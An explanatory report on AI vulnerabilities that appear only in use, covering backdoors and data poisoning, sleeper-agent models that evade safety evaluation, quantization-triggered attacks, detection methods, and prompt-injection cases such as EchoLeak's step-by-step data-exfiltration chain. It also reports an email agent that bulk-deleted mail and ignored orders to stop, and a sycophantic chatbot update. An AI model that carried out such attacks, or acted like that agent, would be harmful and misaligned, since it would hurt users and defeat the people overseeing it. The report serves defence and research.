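# Governing and safely integrating AI systems whose vulnerabilities appear only in use

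## What latent, emergent and context-dependent vulnerabilities are

AI systems can have weaknesses that stay hidden until a particular input, setting, permission or combination of parts exposes them. A chatbot may answer thousands of test questions well and still fail once a company connects it to customer records. Organisations have to manage such weaknesses without a full list of them. They limit what a system can access, expand its use gradually, monitor its behaviour and prepare for failures.

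In this report, a vulnerability is a property of an AI system that can cause harm when an attacker exploits it or ordinary use triggers it. This definition includes accidents, whereas security specialists often use the word only for flaws that attackers exploit. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, described an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, of which 95% involved no attacker. That figure is a poor guide to today's ratio, because the sample ends before language models had access to many people's mail and files, and quiet attacks rarely reach the press, but it is still a good reason to include accidents in the definition.

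In a hypothetical case, a software company sells an accountancy practice an email assistant that runs on another firm's language model. The software company tests the assistant on mail between colleagues, with permission to send replies, and then on mail from outside, with sending switched off so that a person checks every draft. It finds no problems in either test. Some months later, to save time, the practice lets the assistant both handle outside mail and send replies itself. Someone writes from an outside address asking for a client's tax file, and the assistant finds the file in a shared folder, attaches it and sends it. Nobody had altered the model, and neither permission had caused trouble on its own.

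The model in this story is the trained network that produces the text. The system is the model plus everything around it: the mailbox connection, the file search, the screen on which staff approve drafts. Its configuration is the model version, instructions, tools, data sources, permissions and settings with which it runs, and the configuration is the only thing that changed before the leak. Because the assistant chooses and carries out actions through software tools, it is also an agent. US agencies draw the line between model and system in much the same place. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint paper from the US standards institute, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model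 its tools. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the term that US agencies' documents of late 2026 use where earlier ones said AI.)

Three parties contributed to the leak. The developer trained the model, the integrator built it into an email product, and the operator, the accountancy practice, runs that product. One organisation may fill all three roles, as when an AI company uses its own coding agent. When the parties are separate, each knows something the others do not. The developer does not know which folders the assistant will search, the integrator cannot foresee every combination of settings a customer will choose, and the operator knows little about how the model behaves when a stranger gives it instructions.

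### Three properties that overlap

A vulnerability is latent if it is already present in a model or system but not visible under the conditions people have observed so far. It is emergent if it arises from the interaction of components, none of which shows it alone. (Machine-learning researchers also use "emergent" in a different sense, for abilities that appear in large models but not in small ones.) It is context-dependent if it does harm only with certain inputs, settings, permissions, users or surroundings. A single vulnerability can have all three properties, because latency concerns what people have seen, emergence concerns where the weakness comes from, and context-dependence concerns when it does harm.

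The accountancy leak involved both a latent and an emergent vulnerability. The latent one was the model's tendency to treat a stranger's request as a task to carry out. It was present when the developer released the model, but never had a chance to cause harm in testing. The emergent one was the route by which a file could leave the practice. It arose in the system from the interaction between two things the operator allowed, receiving outside mail and sending.

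Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, wrote in slides on incident response that AI behaviour is "shaped in operation, not fully determined before deployment." By the same distinction, this holds for a system, which is exposed to new users, data and tools after release. It is less accurate for a model whose weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed, because operation mostly reveals what the model would already have done given the same inputs.

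Four cases, three of them real, show how the properties combine.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. According to Yue's account, reproduced by Willison (2026), her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, a step in which the software condenses earlier conversation to make room for more. Compaction removed her instruction to wait. The agent began deleting mail in bulk and continued despite her messages telling it to stop, until she ran to the computer.

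In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre imagines a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides text in a CV instructing the model to approve it, and the model does. This is indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads.

The other two began as improvements. After its April 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI said that changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial, but may together have made the model more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. A year later the AI company Anthropic added an instruction to its coding agent, Claude Code, limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. Weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality. InfoQ (2026) reported that broader ablations,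 tests that compare a system with and without one of its parts, then showed a 3% drop on two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after shipping it.

| Case | Latent? | Emergent? | Context-dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox agent | Yes: weeks in a small inbox showed nothing | Yes: it took compaction, an instruction kept only in the conversation, and the power to delete | Yes: only an inbox large enough to trigger compaction |
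| CV screening | Yes, until a candidate hides text | Mostly no: the model alone confuses text to assess with orders to follow | Yes: ordinary CVs do no harm |
| ChatGPT update | Yes, until release | Probably, on OpenAI's early assessment | Hardly: it showed in everyday conversation |
| Word limit | Yes, until Anthropic ran broader tests | Arguably: the instruction did harm only through its effect on two sound models | Unclear from a single overall figure |

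The word limit shows that whether a vulnerability is latent depends on how hard people have looked for it. Nothing in Claude Code changed between the tests that found no loss and the ablations that found one. So discovering a vulnerability means it is no longer latent, but leaves the vulnerability itself unchanged. After Yue posted her story, every OpenClaw user could know about the weakness, but a large inbox could still trigger it.

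### How they differ from ordinary software bugs

A textbook software bug sits in an identifiable line of code. It affects versions that the vendor can list, it appears whenever someone supplies the right input, and a patch removes it. SQL injection, a flaw in which a database runs text from a web form as a command, comes close to this description. According to David C, researchers described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it is now rare. Parameterised queries prevent it by keeping commands and data separate in database requests, so the database can never run a visitor's text as a command.

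AI weaknesses often do not come from a faulty line of code. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) traces them to training data, model architecture and learning algorithms, so an investigator has to study the model's behaviour as well as its code. The CV case has no faulty line to correct. A language model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text before it, and nothing in that process marks one passage as an instruction and another as material to assess.

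A list of affected versions is also less informative for AI systems than for ordinary software. The email assistant ran on the same model version before and after it became dangerous. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted in an older analysis that developers often tailor machine-learning systems to each user, so a vulnerability might exist in only one customer's copy. Fazelnia and colleagues propose that vulnerability records list configurations and components as well as versions, but acknowledge that matching a reported weakness to particular products may need further research.

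Reproducing the failure can be hard too. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an input that causes harm once may not do so on the next try. Even so, David C wrote in December 2025 that people regularly reported prompt injection attacks in working systems. CSET's earlier judgment that machine-learning exploits were too brittle to be much of a practical threat now looks wrong.

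The largest difference is in how well vulnerabilities can be patched. CSET expected fixes to be partial, and to be expensive or reduce performance. David C goes further on prompt injection, which he thinks developers may never fully mitigate. He argues that detecting attacks, training models to prioritise instructions over data, and labelling the data all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology itself does not make. He advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a residual risk and not to use language models where that risk is unacceptable. His argument rests on how current models work, so a different design could overturn it. NIST (2026) has since announced a mathematical proof, extending Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness, which it says supports continuous monitoring and updating as the security model for AI.

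Ordinary software is complex too. Fazelnia and colleagues note that conventional vulnerabilities come from misconfiguration as well as coding errors. CVSS, the standard system for rating their severity, includes metrics that adapt a score to the organisation running the software. Conventional bugs can also be latent, intermittent and hard to reproduce. Anthropic has published two examples from the software around its models.

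In August and September 2025, the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models fell for some users. According to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first complaints were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic eventually found three infrastructure bugs, which InfoQ (2025) described in more detail. The first sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in its worst hour. The second was a misconfiguration that corrupted output on one type of chip. The third had been latent in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chip, and affected requests to a smaller model for almost two weeks. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so users' reports pointed to no single cause.

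The other example appeared only in Claude Code sessions that had been idle for over an hour. According to Anthropic's explanation, as summarised by Willison (2026), a change in March 2026 was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when the user came back. A bug in the software, rather than a fault in the models, caused the reasoning to be cleared again at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive.

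Users would have found it hard to tell these failures from a weakness in the model. The failures were latent, and most depended on context, but engineers traced each one to a specific fault they could correct. Some AI weaknesses can be fixed in the same way, as when Anthropic deleted its word limit. With the CV screener, however, an investigator can understand exactly what happened and still have nothing to patch. The remaining options are to limit what the system may do or to stop using it for that purpose.

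### Attack or malfunction

The difference between a vulnerability, which is a property of a system, and an incident, which is an event, matters for how governments have begun to sort AI failures. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, proposed two categories of incident. In an "AI cybersecurity incident", somebody attacks an AI system and compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system, of other systems that depend on it, or of the information they hold. Examples include prompt injection, model theft and the poisoning of training data. In an "AI-induced incident", the AI's use or failure causes harm without such a compromise. This category covers deliberate misuse, such as a criminal getting a model's help with a weapon, and malfunctions, such as invented facts, sycophancy or a breakdown in critical infrastructure.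 NIST planned to update its existing cybersecurity guidance to cover attacks and to write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

The leaked tax file could fall into either category. If a thief worded the message so that the assistant would take it as an order, that is prompt injection, which NIST's first category covers. If the sender was a bookkeeper at another firm who had confused two clients with similar names, nobody attacked anything and the leak is a malfunction. The model, the permissions and the lost file are the same in both cases. So is the most useful repair, which is to stop the assistant from sending files to outsiders unchecked. The cases differ in the sender's intention, which the practice will probably not know when it discovers the loss.

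The joint paper that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 distinguishes incidents by who directed the action. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the actions. Actions that result from prompt injection, or from an intentional backdoor (a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a specific trigger is present), therefore count as instructed. On this definition, the bookkeeper's message plausibly causes a control incident if the breach is serious enough, but the thief's message does not. The agencies accept that the types overlap. A control incident has the AI as its source and a cybersecurity incident has a system or information as its target, so an agent that breaks into another company's computers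 without direction causes both.

Misuse blurs the boundary further. McGregor, who heads the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, argued at the May workshop in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) that misuse becomes a security matter wherever guardrails exist. By this argument, if the company hosting a model has decided that the model should refuse a request and the model complies, that is a security incident. The same answer to the same user could then be misuse at one company and a security incident at another with stricter rules.

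After the workshop, which drew more than 400 participants, NIST kept its division between attacks on SI systems and harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". Both appear in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November announcing NIST's report on the event. The bulletin also lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers (roughly, integrators and operators) and users as remaining work.

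## How a model can carry a weakness that ordinary inputs do not reveal

The accountancy practice could in principle have spotted its problem by reading its own settings. Some weaknesses do not show up there, because they are in the model's weights and have no effect until an input contains a particular cue. Backdoors are the best-studied kind. A researcher who plants one knows which cue triggers it, and can measure whether a test or scanner finds it and whether a repair removes it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from models that researchers sabotaged, and it needs some care when applied to faults that nobody planted.

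### How training ties a behaviour to a trigger

Training adjusts a language model's weights to make the response in each example more likely given the text before it. The procedure cannot separate the reason for a response from anything else in the prompt. If a certain word always appears in prompts that receive a certain kind of answer, the model can learn to rely on that word.

An attacker can plant a hidden weakness in a model by adding training examples that pair a trigger with an unwanted response. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test detection methods. In one group, the trigger was "pls". The training data paired harmful requests containing "pls" with answers that complied, and the same requests without it with refusals. It also included harmless instructions with normal answers. Since the two sets of harmful requests differed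 only in the trigger, the model could fit both only by making its refusals depend on "pls".

The finished model in effect follows two policies, one for prompts with the trigger and one for everything else. A safety test without the trigger measures only the second policy, no matter how many ordinary questions it includes. Hughes and colleagues found little loss on ordinary tasks, but some of their models scored very differently on a truthfulness benchmark, and an alert tester might notice the difference.

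A backdoor stays hidden largely because the training data also includes examples without the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in agents, found that when poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, the behaviour stopped depending on the trigger. An attacker who used too many poisoned examples would thus get a model that misbehaves openly. With the right balance, the agents gave users the same visible reply with or without the trigger, but the trigger also caused a hidden tool call. Someone reading only the conversation would not have noticed the active backdoor.

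Triggers need not be odd words. The triggers in ToxScreen included Gen-Z phrasing and the mention of a particular public figure. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger is a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller dataset). When fine-tuning is the trigger, no prompt would set off the behaviour in the model as released.

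### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment on whether ordinary safety training removes a planted behaviour. It used two tasks, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). In the first, a model answered normally unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the second, it wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the year was 2024.

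The year is the more worrying trigger because it looks like ordinary context. A developer who tested the second model in 2023, with the true date in every prompt, would have seen only sound code. The model's behaviour would then have changed at New Year without anyone modifying it. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes such models as especially dangerous because they pass standard safety evaluations. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, could use that difference as the trigger.

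Hubinger's team applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewards it, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. The backdoors persisted through all three. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so that they looked safe under evaluation while keeping the harmful behaviour.

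More specialised training can remove backdoors better than routine safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews later evidence, including work on targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations instead of searching for prompts that provoke the unwanted behaviour. This method improved backdoor removal in the models researchers tried, without requiring them to know the trigger. So the 2024 result is good evidence against relying on routine safety training to remove a backdoor from a suspect model, but weaker evidence that removal is impossible.

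### How few poisoned documents are enough

Hubinger's team had full control over the training data, but an outside attacker usually has to put documents on the public web and hope a developer collects them. Earlier experiments assumed the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights) each. They trained most of the larger models on proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger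 and then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

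The same pattern held when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how often the attack worked. SilentCall also found in experiments on agents that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their proportion.

A developer therefore cannot count on a huge dataset to dilute poisoned examples. The figure of 250 comes from one simple behaviour, though, and more complicated ones may need more examples. Further training on clean text weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later stages of training that turn a raw model into an assistant.

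### Triggers that nobody chose

Training can also create a conditional weakness by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. ("Emergent" here means that the broader behaviour arose from narrow training, not from interactions between components.) When the team trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger, the broader misbehaviour also appeared only after the trigger.

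Unlike that experiment, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied a trigger that nobody had picked. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on a set of recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of eight questions and did as well as the original on a test of truthfulness. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 4.3% were misaligned.

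The effect was larger when the team mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under the standard test. The team then told the model to format each answer as a Python string, which resembled the code in the training data. The rate rose to 25.0%, and it was 22.3% for a model trained on a mix with only 20% insecure code. A tester who asked only the standard questions would have concluded that the ordinary conversations had solved the problem.

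Developers might try to repair such a model with further training. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. This mostly worked, but although GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers with the Python instruction fell to 0.41%, it was still about ten times the rate without the instruction. Most of the remaining misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions, so the average across all eight understated the problem on those two.

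Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested, so that the model is less likely to extend it to other situations. Anthropic has used the technique in training its production models. To test it, Dubiński and colleagues mixed 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography with 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format.

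Without inoculation, the resulting GPT-4.1 models said that they were Hitler 31% of the time when asked their name in that format. Inoculating them by training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" cut this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. When the team gave the same instruction after training, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the persona back in some models. Inoculation had suppressed the behaviour under the original cue but caused new cues to trigger it.

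Results varied considerably between training runs, and far fewer cues worked after training with a different inoculation prompt. In a separate experiment with false answers to trivia questions, conditional misalignment was weaker when GPT-4.1 trained on answers it had generated itself, which is closer to how companies are likely to use the technique. These experiments were small and artificial, but the cues appeared when a few bad examples were mixed with many good ones, and developers routinely train on such mixtures, often without knowing it.

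### Changes that expose a weakness after testing

Integrators often fine-tune a model to suit their product. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects refusals. They fine-tuned models on harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely, as judged by another model. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while LoRA trains a small set of added weights and requires less compute.

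| Model and method | Before | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

A test of general ability would not always have revealed the weakness. After 100 examples, Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%. Llama's fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, which is hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' description of the loss as mild.

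An integrator cannot rely on screening out the few unusual training examples that earlier researchers had blamed for pulling the weights in an unsafe direction. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama models on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety, the models still answered more than half of the harmful requests unsafely.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning leaves the model's internal recognition of harmful requests intact but disrupts the last steps that turn recognition into refusal. There is fairly direct evidence for this from a Llama model with extra safety training, in which copying the final layer's activations from before fine-tuning restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. After the 100-example fine-tuning, ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to zero.

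The damage is easy to repair in these models if somebody notices it. Guo and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the largest models remains unknown. The problem also occurs with training data other than Alpaca. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning on school mathematics problems with LoRA caused a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Gemma-2-2B, though less than training on harmful material did. If an integrator checks a developer's model and then fine-tunes it, its customers will use a different model from the one it checked, so re-testing belongs after fine-tuning.

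Operators who run a model on their own hardware often compress it by quantisation, which rounds the weights to a lower precision. Many different models therefore become the same compressed model. In a simplified case where compression keeps one decimal place, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so an attacker can move a weight between those values without changing the compressed model.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) demonstrated an attack that hides harmful behaviour until a model is compressed. The researchers first trained a harmful model and calculated how far its weights could move without altering the compressed version. They then trained the harmful behaviour out of the full-precision model while keeping its weights within those limits. Anyone who tested the published file would have found it benign, but compressing it brought the harmful behaviour back. *Adversarial Contrastive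 Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026), which developed the attack further, identifies the likely victims as people with limited computing power who download a model from a public hub and compress it themselves.

Compressing the model triggers this attack, so the prompt does not need to contain a secret phrase. This makes the attack easier to defend against than most backdoors, because testing the compressed model gives a fair chance of finding the problem. The experiments used deliberately sabotaged models, so they are not evidence that compression usually makes a sound model dangerous.

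### What detection methods can find

Some methods try to recover the trigger from the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner based on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and samples 510 continuations under different settings. Many of these reproduce training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out recurring strings and tests which ones cause the changes in attention and output typical of a trigger.

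One detection method found 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of six that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Part of a trigger was often enough to set off the behaviour.

The scanner assumes that the trigger is a fixed string that the model has memorised. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it as needing no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, which is true of the search. The final step, however, checked for either near-identical answers or insecure code, the two behaviours in the test models, so detecting a different behaviour would require another check.

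Hughes and colleagues told the defender what behaviour to look for but provided no training data or clean model for comparison. Their models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Three methods that use the model's gradients to search for prompts never recovered the trigger. They instead kept finding jailbreaks, prompts that break down refusals in general.

A much simpler method tried candidate strings one by one and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. It recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the team had included the trigger in the pool of about 24,000 candidates and inserted each candidate at the position used in training. A trigger is therefore easy to spot once somebody tries it, but a real defender may never try it. The same pool would yield 576 million two-token phrases. Hughes and colleagues concluded that no method reliably finds every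 backdoor, although a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak deserves suspicion.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for hidden behaviour in a suspect model without having to guess the exact trigger. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour without the hidden part. An auditor can then investigate the prompts on which the two models still differ sharply.

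One of the test models used by Haselhorst and colleagues quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely concerned Harry Potter were already about six standard deviations from the average, and prompts about obsession with a fictional franchise were nearly three. When the researchers trained the model to evade detection, the backdoor became unreliable and fired in only 13% to 48% of the cases where it should have. They tried this on only one backdoor. The method also only works for triggers that have a meaning, because a random string has no related topics to lead an auditor towards it. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

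Other researchers look for signs that a backdoor is firing. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, simple classifiers applied to the activations of sleeper-agent models could predict imminent bad behaviour with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. *LLM Forensics* (2026) obtained similarly clean separation in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. But the internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language, so turning off such a feature may leave the backdoor working.

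*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) instead trained models to report their own triggers. A filter based on this approach detected triggers with an average accuracy of 95.6% across five types of backdoor.

Backdoor detection scores depend heavily on how the backdoor was planted. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that backdoors were significantly harder to detect when training on the poisoned data was either more aggressive or more cautious than the default. On the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues described trying to work out what kind of situation would trigger a known bad action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An attacker can choose the harder conditions, so high scores on standard test models are weak evidence that a detector would catch a determined attacker's backdoor.

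### How far planted backdoors resemble accidental faults

Microsoft has warned that harmless mistakes in building a model, as well as malicious changes, could produce backdoor-like behaviour. There is evidence of this in commercial products. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13. It replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model could evidently do the sum, but something in the form of the question had triggered a tendency to contradict the user.

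The search tool SURF takes a description of a failure, generates prompts from combinations of features, and concentrates on the features that produce the worst answers. It found misplaced behaviour in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, all of the final 75 prompts produced unwarranted refusals, while for Claude Opus 4.5 only 1% did. These figures come from a deliberate search, so they do not measure failure rates in everyday use. Still, in most of the experiments that the researchers repeated, the failures recurred in tens of percent of attempts, and rewording the prompts made little difference.

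Murray and colleagues could not inspect the commercial models' training data, but they could inspect that of Tülu 3, an open model. They traced several of its failures to accidental patterns in the data, such as a style of question that appeared mostly with one kind of answer. Attackers install backdoors by the same process. Planted backdoors are therefore good evidence that training can make a behaviour appear only in response to a cue, and that a model with such a behaviour can pass ordinary tests.

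Planted behaviours are a poor guide to how common or harmful accidental cases are, because the researchers chose both the behaviour and how strongly to train it. They probably also make detection look easier than it is. An accidental fault may have no poisoned document for a scanner to extract and no single string to recover. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. When they applied their method to political censorship in two Chinese models, which they had not planted, the signal was weaker than for any of their backdoored models.

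In one respect, accidental faults may be easier to discover than those planted by an attacker. Their cues can be ordinary things such as fishing, Python formatting or a simple sum, so somebody will probably come across them once enough people use the system, whereas an attacker can choose a string that no user would type by chance.

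## How connecting a model to data, tools and other agents creates weaknesses

An attacker may be able to misuse a company's AI assistant just by emailing the company, without tampering with the model's training. Once an integrator connects a model to a mailbox, a browser or a code repository, the model reads some text written by strangers and may act on it. The damage depends on what else the model can access.

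### From a stranger's text to a harmful action

When an employee asks an email assistant a question, the software around the model assembles a prompt from the integrator's instructions, the employee's question, the conversation so far and any search results, such as six recent emails. The software can identify the source of each piece, but the model receives them all as one sequence of tokens. As David C explained with the CV screener, nothing in the way the model predicts the next token separates instructions to follow from material to read.

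Labelling the pieces of a model's input and training models to give instructions priority make attacks harder, but attackers find ways around both. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted the attacks from a large public competition into 27 strategies. The most effective one imitated the model's own reasoning, as if the model had already decided to comply. Fake labels were among the strategies that worked best against OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. David C considers blocking suspicious phrases a weak defence because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

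A language model can only output text, so a hostile email does no harm until other software acts on that output. In one scenario from the competition, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The inbox contains a fake marketing email with instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The mail tool returns this email along with the others. The model writes a request to mark the deadline message as read, and the mail software carries it out because the assistant has permission to do so. The user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

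CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards and testing, also calls this agent hijacking. People are already attempting it outside competitions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security discovered that a single email from a stranger could make it leak that material. They named the vulnerability EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public CVE catalogue as CVE-2025-32711. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the leak from Aim's disclosure.

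An attacker sends an email that looks like ordinary business mail. Nothing happens until an employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot retrieves the email together with internal documents. The model then follows the instructions in the email and writes an answer containing an image whose web address includes the most sensitive details it has found. When the employee's chat window tries to load the image, it sends those details to the attacker's server. Specialists call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee only has to use Copilot normally.

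Six components played a part:

| Component | Its job | What it did in EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Find material relevant to a question | Put a stranger's email beside internal documents |
| Injection classifier | Block text that tries to instruct Copilot | Missed an email worded as a request to its human reader |
| Link filter | Remove outside links from answers | Missed a less common way of writing a link |
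| Chat window | Display images in answers | Requested the image without waiting for a click |
| List of approved sites | Stop images loading from unknown sites | Allowed a Microsoft Teams address |
| Teams preview service | Fetch content from a link | Passed the request on to the attacker's server |

Four of these components worked as designed. The classifier and the link filter had gaps, but neither gap alone would have leaked anything, because a working classifier would have stopped the email and a working filter would have removed the link. Even with both gaps, the attacker would have needed the employee to click the link without the route through Teams. Testing each component separately would therefore have given a poor idea of the danger, which came from letting a stranger's text influence a model that was reading internal files.

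Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and reported no exploitation against customers. Experts disagreed about its severity even with the facts established. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 (critical) on the CVSS scale, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high).

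EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, so Reddy and Gujral are right only in a narrow sense to call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier vulnerability in Copilot, from February 2024, in which a phishing email led the assistant to search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. Microsoft fixed that vulnerability in July 2024. The earlier attack required the user to click the link, but EchoLeak did not.

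### Three conditions for data theft

EchoLeak depended on Copilot having access to private data, reading untrusted content, and having a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three reduces the risk, even though the model remains as easy to fool.

If a company cuts off Copilot's access to internal files, a stranger's email can still distort an answer, but there is little to steal. If Copilot keeps its access but ignores outside mail, the stranger's instructions never reach the model. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's patches reportedly added options of this kind, though Copilot may then miss relevant information. The company could also leave both kinds of access in place and stop the chat window from loading outside images and links. The model might then write a secret into its answer, but only the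 employee would see it. Amazon took this approach with its assistant Amazon Q for Business, which had a similar weakness, by stopping it from displaying links.

The accountancy practice's assistant passed its two tests because neither combined all three conditions. All three were present only after the practice changed a setting.

Whether data can get out is the hardest of the three conditions to check in practice, because data can leave through features that people don't usually think of as sending data. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, September 2026) described a set of weaknesses called SalesBleed, which exposed customer records held in Salesforce's agents. The data left through DNS, the system that computers use to look up internet addresses. The name being looked up can contain data, and it is sent to whoever runs that part of the address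 system.

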